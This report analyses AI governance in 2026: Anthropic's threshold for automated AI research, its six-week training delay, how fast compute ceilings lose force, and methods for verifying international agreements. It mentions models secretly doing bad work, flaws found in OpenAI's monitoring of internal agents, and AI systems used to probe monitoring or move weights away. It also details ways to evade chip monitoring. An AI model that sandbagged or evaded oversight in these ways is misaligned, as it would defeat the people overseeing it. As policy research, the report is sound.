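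By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued that it already had. On 10 November the company declared in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed from current ones.

It makes sense for an early warning to rely on expectations, because the danger could arrive before there is proof. But a company allowed to rely on expectations can also choose when to announce them, and outsiders have little to check the announcement against. If the trigger were written into law, it would need a measure that an inspector could calculate from records.

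Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The measures listed in its policy are stronger security, complete logs of important development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. The policy also recommends much stricter precautions for the whole industry, but Anthropic declines to adopt these unconditionally while competitors might not. An earlier version included a promise to stop training if the company could not be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, nine months before announcing that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's explanation that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while rivals raced ahead.

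### Six weeks and fourteen days

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

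The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, was less impressed. Its response, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), estimates that the training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from modelling AI progress with and without the delay. On that estimate, postponing the training run by two to three weeks delays dangerous capabilities by about one day.

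The ratio is less surprising given that Anthropic postponed one large run and let smaller-scale research continue. A simplified calculation, separate from the forecasters' own, shows how that research can offset part of the delay. If the run would take three months and methods improve threefold a year, the slow end of the estimates that Barnett cites, six weeks of research reduces the compute needed by about 12%. The later run then reaches the same result in 80 days instead of 91, which leaves 31 days of the original 42-day delay. At the fast end, sixtyfold a year, only about eight days remain. Competitors can remove most of the remaining delay, because Anthropic's postponement hardly changes the date the dangerous capability arrives if another company would have reached it first.

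Amodei and the forecasters can therefore both be right. A six-week delay is a large sacrifice for one company in a close race, even though it gives everyone else little extra time. This is a good argument for applying such delays to all the companies.

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is a short version of the deployment lag in California's SB 27. If a new internal model arrived every two months, each would be unavailable for that research for about a quarter of its time as the newest model. Staff would use the previous model meanwhile, so the company would lose only the new model's improvement over it. A nine-month lag would be about twenty times as long and would often keep several generations of models out of capabilities research at once. If Anthropic publishes the results, the trial could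 still show whether a company can separate capabilities research from other work well enough to apply a lag.

Lifland's larger complaint is that Amodei appears to think a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. The AI Futures Project believes reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and wants an immediate pause in AI research followed by negotiations. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The six-week delay cannot settle that dispute because it tested neither a long halt nor whether others would join one.

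### Restricting research through the product

In June 2026 Anthropic reduced its model's help with some questions about AI research without telling users. It later reversed the policy.

Making public models worse at AI research restricts the wrong people if the aim is to prevent self-improvement. Anthropic's staff have internal models, so the company's own research can continue while outside researchers, including those who work on safety, get worse answers. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new models until its filters against misuse improve, but its internal research can continue during that pause. Plan A would make public models bad at AI research too, but it would combine this with inspections of the sites where companies do their own research.

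The secrecy was also a problem because a user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or has been made to underperform. An evaluator who tests the public version could underestimate the company's actual capabilities, and research that relied on the model's advice could go wrong without anyone noticing. Developers also worry that a model might secretly do bad work for reasons of its own, which is harder to recognise when the company deliberately makes the model underperform without disclosing it.

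Telling users about the rule would solve much of this but make evasion easier. A customer who knows the rule can divide a research project into ordinary programming questions, and a filter strict enough to catch those would obstruct programmers in general. Product restrictions can keep a released model from casually helping a covert project, but a regulator would need rules for internal use to reach the research inside a company, and its evaluators would need access to an unrestricted version of the model.

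### What a regulator could have learned

By the summer of 2026, an official who read everything Anthropic published would have known that Claude wrote most of the company's code and could run well-defined experiments better than people. By mid-November, the official would also have known that outside evaluators thought progress had roughly doubled and that the company considered its own threshold met. This information was enough to justify an inspection, but it would not have been enough to enforce most of the proposed laws.

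Timing is one difficulty. In August, a regulator enforcing a legal limit of twice the old pace would have read in Anthropic's public report that the company was below the limit, while the private report left the matter open. A company can also summarize its evidence poorly even when its conclusion is right. METR (2026) agreed that the models in Anthropic's February risk report were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence for this. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as negative.

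The evaluators depended on the company's goodwill. Anthropic could decline their requests and decide what they published, and METR acknowledges that criticising redactions might cost it access in future. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish research methods, but a poor reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. Amodei now favours putting evaluators with employee-like access inside companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this as one of five principles for legislation.

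Even full access to Anthropic would reveal little about its rivals. Bot Mutiny also reports a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, which found vulnerabilities in the system the company was using in July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its working systems. An inspector who relied on a company's logs would first have to confirm that they were complete.

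METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its chips between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part midway, before the evaluators had reached any conclusion. This gap is the most telling because SB 27's cap on research compute would require the state to verify a closely related division at every large developer.

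## How fast a compute ceiling loses its force

A ceiling set at a fixed number of training operations weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations to train today, 100 times MIRI's ceiling of 10^24. If algorithmic progress cuts the requirement threefold a year, the model would fit under the ceiling in about 4.2 years. At 60-fold a year, it would fit in about 1.1 years. Both rates come from published research.

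### Measuring algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, set the historical baseline. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. The team then treated each later model as if it had more weights and more training data than it did. The rate of progress is the yearly growth in these inflated figures that best fits the results. On this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a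 yearly reduction of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out the later training that produced reasoning models. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the study's authors, says this assumption is false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft agreement, uses newer models and a simpler method. For each of twelve levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that had reached the level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The lines show the compute needed to reach a level falling by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the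 levels with better data is about 60-fold, and the median is 16-fold. Scher's guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The average of 60 is less reliable than the median because a few very steep lines pull it up. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week, so the difference mostly reflects how efficiently the two companies trained their models. Without Grok 3 and one other model, the average falls to 44 and the median stays at 16. Critics pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained for these tests. Even so, one critic who called the method unreliable forecast a 13-fold reduction in the compute needed on the same index over the following year.

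*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. That figure depends heavily on 12 of Meta's Llama models, which the analysis uses to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. Direct comparisons in the same paper have a median of about tenfold but range from twofold to 400-fold. After reviewing these studies, Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

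Controlled experiments give lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from scratch using the public methods and data of successive years from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, and better data contributed more than three times as much as better model design. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's ceiling. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations and estimated that efficiency rose 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

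Much of the spread comes from differences in what the studies measure. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly others can match a capability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier because a developer can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% of its training compute. Developers working towards new capabilities have no stronger model to distil, so their progress is probably slower.

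The lower rates are the better guide if governments call a halt before anyone builds a dangerous model. After that, the higher rates apply, because the dangerous model can help to train smaller copies.

### How long the margin lasts

The life of a ceiling follows from two numbers:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ ceiling) ÷ log(yearly saving)

The table applies this to a ceiling of 10^24 operations and a model that needs 10^26. The last column assumes that a ban on research halves the logarithmic rate, so a saving that used to take one year takes two.

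| Yearly saving | Source of the rate | Years until the model fits | Years with a research ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
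| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If a ban halved the rate of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly saving in compute would become 1.7-fold, and a 60-fold saving would become 7.7-fold. Halving is an illustration, since nobody has measured how much a ban would slow research. If AI tools doubled the rate of progress, a ban that halved it would only restore the old pace.

The starting requirement matters as much as the rate and is just as uncertain. Every figure in the table would halve if the dangerous model needed 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, and double if it needed 10^28.

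Progress also continues while governments negotiate. MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, a training run of 10^24 operations can now produce a model that would have needed 10^25 then, and two years of talks would use up a hundredfold margin before anyone signed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the limit may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

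### Why a fall in price is a different measure

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of running a model, whereas a training ceiling limits the number of computing operations used to train it.

Prices fall even without better algorithms, because chips get cheaper and competition reduces companies' profit margins. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a study that tried to remove both effects by looking only at openly downloadable models and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The study found a remaining efficiency gain of about threefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines a price-based estimate of this kind with three estimates of training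 efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold a year.

Price and training compute can even move in opposite directions. Developers often train a small model on far more data than would be most efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run. This lowers the price of each answer but uses more training compute.

Two of Alibaba's Qwen models show the reverse. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. The older model was well above MIRI's ceiling and the newer one was slightly below it. But Scher notes that the newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers. An official who looked only at prices would have missed that a model this capable could now be trained under the ceiling.

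### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an earlier network design, at several sizes. At about 10^15 operations, all the changes they tested together cut the compute requirement about eightfold. The transformer's advantage then grew with the size of the run. They extended this trend to about 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical leading model of 2023, and added estimates for other changes, which gave a total saving of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that saving.

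If this pattern holds generally, much of what looked like new discoveries came from a few old ones, which yielded larger gains as companies bought more chips. The compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A ceiling would stop that growth and also part of the algorithmic progress.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a cap like MIRI's would stay effective longer than MIRI expects, which weakens the case for restricting research. Working from an earlier version of the experiments, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. A hundredfold margin would last 3.9 years at the first rate and 7.2 years at the second.

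The argument is plausible, but the experiments behind it stayed below 10^18 operations, so the results for leading models rest on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also covered only pretraining. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because it rewards successes and weak models rarely succeed, but no one has measured this properly.

MIRI's ceiling is also high enough that a permitted run already gets most of the benefit of the transformer. Developers lose only the gains that appear above 10^24 operations. Below that level they can still improve their data and methods, and the two Qwen models show how quickly that can produce results.

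A ceiling would also prevent some discoveries. A method that looks mediocre in a small test may be excellent in a large one, which the ceiling would rule out. This helps limit capabilities while the agreement holds. If the agreement collapsed, companies could try years of untested ideas at full scale, and progress might jump.

### Whether Plan A leaves research too free

Plan A, which holds back algorithms more than compute, lets the largest training runs grow from about 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035. Forethought doubts that regulators could hold algorithms back while training runs grow this much, because larger runs make it easier to notice improvements whose benefits depend on scale. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that someone would soon discover it.

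A critic commenting online on *AI 2040* objected to the plan's publication rule because researchers might find and share an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted legal penalties for sharing new results, similar to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons.

A defender called this overstated, since regulators in the scenario do try to slow algorithmic progress. A co-author repeated the argument that publication weakens the incentive to do algorithmic research, but accepted that some progress would continue and said alignment research probably could not succeed without it. The critic was not persuaded, since researchers had given away most of the advances behind modern AI.

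Another reader doubted that a small laboratory could make such a breakthrough, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That figure is close to the 88% in the experiments, but it describes past gains, and a future method could still work well on small machines. Dependence on scale is also a problem for Plan A, since the plan supplies the large clusters where such methods work best. Forethought's objection is therefore more damaging than the critic's, because it follows from the growth in compute that the plan intends, while the critic's depends on a discovery that may never come.

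One participant in the same discussion preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms advance, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. If most progress depends on scale, this is the more promising approach, because a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well.

### Training across many sites, longer reasoning and new methods

Even without gains in efficiency, a developer can evade a ceiling by spreading a training run across many small clusters. A cluster of sixteen H100s would be small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft. A hundred such clusters would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. At the optimistic speed MIRI assumes, together they could reach 10^24 operations in about a week and 10^26 in two years.

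That calculation assumes that the clusters lose no time exchanging data, which is unrealistic over ordinary internet connections. But leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods that need less communication. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may contain, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using intelligence agencies. A memory limit would be the least intrusive. Large models would no longer fit, but the limit would do little against a small but dangerous model.

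A model can also make up for weaker training by using more compute at inference. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. If progress is threefold a year, another one-off gain of that size would make a ceiling lose its force 2.1 years sooner.

Barnett sees a partial safeguard if dangerous performance takes an enormous amount of inference, because only large, monitored sites can supply that much. The safeguard fails when each harmful task costs little to run. Scher cites a study in which language models wrote programs that exploit software flaws for about $24 per success.

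A sudden improvement in methods could also save much more compute than the sevenfold estimate for the transformer suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's saving at 352-fold for models of 2023 size. A new design with that advantage at 10^24 operations would immediately bring the capabilities of a 10^26-operation model under the ceiling.

### Which losses governments could reverse

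*The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to undo. The ratings are based on Barnett's judgement rather than measurements.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can operate without people |
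| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The paper also describes how restrictions on research may fail if states refuse inspections or nobody punishes violations, and how that failure can lead directly to distributed training, more efficient algorithms and new methods. A political failure may therefore cause permanent technical losses, even if a later government corrects the failure itself.

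Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting before the evidence is clear. Governments would track existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring devices, follow what AI systems can do and open talks with rivals. These steps require little sacrifice compared with a halt, and would make a later ceiling easier to enforce. But none of them slows algorithmic progress, so the longer governments wait to impose the ceiling, the lower they will have to set it.

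## Checking compliance: chips, data centres and researchers

Governments that agreed to a ceiling, a zone or a ban would each want evidence that the others were obeying it. Data and methods are easy to copy in secret, so nearly every proposal for collecting that evidence starts with chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives several reasons, including that leading models need enormous computing power and that the sites supplying it are large enough for outsiders to notice. According to the brief, the amount of computing power used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade.

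Inspectors can learn from the chips whether anyone has exceeded the training ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, but they can learn much less about whether a company is using existing models to improve AI.

### From the factory to the rack

Inspectors can track new chips most easily at the factory. Few plants make advanced AI chips, and those plants depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Inspectors stationed at the plants could compare the number of chips produced with the number shipped and record each buyer. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips already sold. Smuggled chips may leave no reliable paperwork, governments may stockpile hardware before signing an agreement, and armed forces may refuse to open their data centres.

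Even accurate sales records can differ widely from the number of chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. The difference arises because the estimate assumes that a chip enters use three months after delivery. Inspectors who compared sales with running chips would therefore find a fifth missing even if nobody had broken the rules, and would have to count the chips in warehouses and half-built sites.

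Once chips reach a data centre, inspectors can count them, record them and install cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Inspectors could do this now if governments let them in. To check a chip's location remotely, servers around the world would send it requests and time its signed replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the method depends on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

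Power use is another way to check large sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines. Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts, which a small business could use without attracting attention.

Phones and home computers matter little for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run across scattered sites was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model's, and even that used specialised AI chips. *Plan A* estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

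### Telling training from inference

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. The site's electricity meter is only a modest help. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings to be a poor guide if the operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

They think a limit on the cables is more promising. Inspectors would let the chips in a group of, say, 128 exchange data quickly with each other but allow only a slow connection to anything outside the group. Groups that train a model together must keep sharing corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of corrections comes to about a terabyte, which would take 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. The same connection could carry thousands of short replies every second, because a page of text takes only a few kilobytes. Developers can compress the corrections, so the limit would slow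 large training runs without ruling them out. The limit needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

Another approach is to check the work the chips do. Devices called network taps, attached to the site's cables, record a short mathematical fingerprint of all the data that passes. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but if anyone alters the data later, it will no longer match the fingerprint. Inspectors pick pieces of work at random, demand the original data, and have a secure computer repeat the calculation. Repeating a normal reply takes little computation, because the reply depends on a fixed, declared model and a small amount of text. An operator could not pass off a newly trained set of weights as a reply, because the weights depend on trillions of words and months of computation. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute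 verification*, a 2026 working paper, describes a system of this kind that could link each run of a model to the hardware it used and the time it ran.

Inspectors would need to re-run only a small share of the calculations. If they re-ran one in every thousand, they would have a 95% chance of catching an operator who hid 3,000 forbidden calculations among the legal ones. This method works only if the taps record everything that leaves the site.

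The last step is to add up the chip-hours. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 97% of their time. The unexplained 3% comes to 216,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations at a realistic speed. At that rate, the operator could pass MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations in a little over three months. If inspectors accounted for 99.9%, it would take eight years. A reader in the online discussion of *AI 2040* quotes the plan's standard as 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute. They object that the plan has no comparable figure for how much information could secretly leave through the monitored connections.

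### Six layers of evidence

The fullest account of how these methods fit together is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews. It divides the problem into four questions:

- Did the developer use its chips as it declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
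- Did the known data centres do any large undeclared work?
- Do any large data centres or scattered collections of chips remain hidden?

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of answering them, which they call layers. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make each chip log traces of its work for confidential analysis | States must trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
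| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use and similar signals, and repeat samples of declared work | Needs separate trusted computers and tests that nobody has perfected |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations privately | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
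| Interviews | Question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well they can lie |
| National intelligence | Use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The six layers are not fully independent. Whistleblowing and interviews both fail if a project employs only a few loyal people, and spies would also find it harder to penetrate such a project. Taps and sensors both rely on a trusted place to analyse what they record. Still, an operator who defeated the taps would also have to explain the electricity use and keep the staff quiet.

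Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power. They suggest confining verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

### How close the methods are to use

Three surveys agree that states could eventually check large data centres, but they differ about what is possible today. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements very soon. Most of the techniques they list need years of development, but inspectors with enough physical access could often do without them. The disagreement is mainly about politics. The Oxford team assumes that armies and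 intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it, so it rules out simply letting foreign inspectors look around.

The Oxford team also makes its task harder by assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, and that better methods will quickly raise what a given number of chips can do. It proposes combining simple verification devices in every data centre with a jointly checked data centre that analyses the devices' records without revealing secrets. The team is much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where it expects only limited verification even after five years. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips for months at a time, so their confidence does not extend to MIRI's limit of sixteen chips.

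Inspectors can already visit sites, interview staff, count chips and mount cameras with ordinary equipment. Many AI chips also have features that restrict which software they run or block the machine's owner from accessing a calculation, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these features would withstand a well-funded government.

Companies and engineers have tested a few other methods. Repeating a calculation exactly requires software that performs the arithmetic in the same order every time. The American company Thinking Machines reports that this slows its work by about 5%, and China's DeepSeek also uses such software in production. Memory wiping, which is less advanced, would overwrite everything in a rack of chips at intervals so that no half-trained model can stay there. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently left more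 than 100 terabytes untouched, enough to hold a hundred copies of a leading open model. Keeping bulk storage outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

The other verification methods exist mostly as designs. No one has demonstrated a complete system that resists a state's attempts to defeat it, and the jointly trusted data centre remains a proposal. IFP recommends hardware testbeds, prize competitions and research programmes at two federal science agencies to speed up the work.

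Estimates of the time needed to develop monitoring technology are short, but they assume that someone starts the work. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one device, a tamper-resistant processor fitted beside existing chips, in less than two years. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring methods still needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the technology in that plan would take one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations building it.

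Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware for Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars and the addition to each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1% of its cost, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, says that taps on the cables between a site and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the site's cost, or under $1 million for the same site. Taps on the much busier connections inside the site are harder, and Cankaya expects they will have to be introduced gradually.

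### The chips that nobody finds

*Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% are in large sites that governments could declare. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and factories. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

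The 1.5% could refer to China's own chips or to the world's. One author explained in the *AI 2040* discussion that the scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. This is consistent with the 1.5% figure if it refers to China's own chips and China owns about a sixth of the world's. A country that hid 1.5% of the world's chips would have 3 million H100-equivalents.

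A simple calculation, much cruder than the authors' own model, shows what the estimate depends on. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 500,000 H100-equivalents perform about 6.3 × 10^27 operations a year. In Plan A, legal training runs reach about 10^32 operations by 2035, when AI matches top human experts. The covert project must therefore wait until better methods have cut the requirement 16,000-fold, after which one year of training would be enough:

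years of waiting = log(operations needed ÷ operations available in a year) ÷ log(yearly saving)

| Yearly saving from better methods | 500,000 chips, 10^32 needed | 3 million chips, 10^32 needed | 500,000 chips, 4 × 10^28 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14.0 years | 11.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 3-fold | 8.8 years | 7.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | 4.2 years | 3.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 0.5 years |

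A twofold saving each year gives about the same delay as the scenario's covert-project branch. One reader of that branch worked out that the project reaches expert-level AI in about 2043, 13 years after the deal takes full effect. If the saving is tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the delay drops to about four years. Having six times as many chips shortens the delay far less.

The last column uses a much lower compute requirement. A reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* pointed out that the fictional company in *AI 2027* needed only 4 × 10^28 operations to build its most advanced system, and asked whether a covert project could do the same with a new, brain-like design. The reply was that sudden advances that need far less compute than the leading projects use have been rare. The comparison also favours the covert project, because the fictional company had a vast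 AI workforce inventing its methods. Still, the estimate of a decade depends on how much compute dangerous AI needs, which nobody knows.

The estimate also assumes that the covert project gets no new chips and does not steal the weights of a stronger model, and that regulators keep algorithmic progress slow, since much of what legal projects learn would leak to the covert one. The calculation understates some of the project's difficulties. One reader argued that chips mostly fail after about five years and that the project could not replace them. Half a million H100s would also draw some 700 megawatts, although newer chips would need less and the operator could spread them out.

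Under MIRI's halt, the same hidden stock would be an immediate problem, since 500,000 chips together could pass the ceiling of 10^24 operations in less than an hour and a half. Plan A can tolerate such a gap for longer, but *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that this tolerance ends once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, because clusters of that size could be anywhere.

### Why a ban on self-improvement is harder to check

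Inspectors can enforce a training ceiling by measuring a quantity, but to enforce a ban on AI that improves AI, they have to judge the purpose of each piece of work. Much of that work requires no training. A company can ask an existing model to propose a better training method, write the code and analyse the results, all of which is inference and so remains legal under a training ceiling.

AI research also looks like ordinary programming. A request to make a matrix calculation run faster could come from a weather service or from a team building the next AI model, and the code could be identical. Inspectors would have to know who made the request and how the result was used. Slow network connections can keep a terabyte of model weights inside a building, but they do little to stop research results from leaving, because a useful new training method may fit on one page.

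Inspectors would see part of the process, because new methods still need testing and successor models still need training. But under a ban on self-improvement without a ceiling, a training run could be legal unless AI had designed it, and a record of the run would not show who had the ideas. Companies struggle to measure AI's contribution even in their own work, as the gaps in Anthropic's tracking of Claude's code show.

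Rules can make checking easier by physically separating activities. Plan A has dedicated research sites, so inspectors at any other data centre need only confirm that it is serving customers. California's proposed cap on research compute would also be easier to check if companies used different machines for research and for serving customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest another approach, which is to train models to refuse work that would break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more advanced ones.

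Inspectors would also have less time. A large training run takes months, so a check that finds it after a week is still useful. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a software intelligence explosion could be over within days, or far enough along that the cheat could move the weights and methods elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. Random checks of old records would then be too slow. Forethought also expects a cheat to use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for flaws in the monitoring, and wants AI systems worldwide to have safeguards against helping with this.

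Deleting the dangerous model would not be enough, because nobody can prove to another country that every copy is gone. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett argues that secure logs would not solve this, because a developer might still be able to extract the weights from its own hardware, and could do so more easily than an outsider. Memory wiping can show that a particular machine is clean, but it cannot rule out a copy stored elsewhere, such as on a disconnected disk.

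A government that banned self-improvement after a company had built a capable AI researcher would have to monitor that company's inference indefinitely, and copies of the AI might already be outside the company when monitoring began. If inspectors cannot trust the monitors, Barnett proposes, as a last resort, switching off the chips and letting rivals confirm that the chips have no power.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and resident auditors

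Monitoring chips reveals little about research, so the people who do the research are an important source of evidence. Under the draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, officials would interview researchers and track their jobs. Each country would also set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers working near the forbidden fields and give anyone who stumbles on a forbidden discovery a secure way to report it.

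The group of researchers to watch may be small. The treaty's notes cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model. If several of them left their jobs and stopped publishing, other governments would probably notice, but a state that trained its own specialists in secret would be harder to catch.

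Interviews work best when officials can compare one person's account with another's and with the site's records. Plan A expresses hope for much better lie detectors, and its scenario relies partly on them to rule out covert projects by 2040. One co-author puts the chance of reliable ones at about two-thirds if AI reaches the level of top experts. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could easily abuse such technology. That risk would make it a poor fit for a treaty that already worries people about surveillance.

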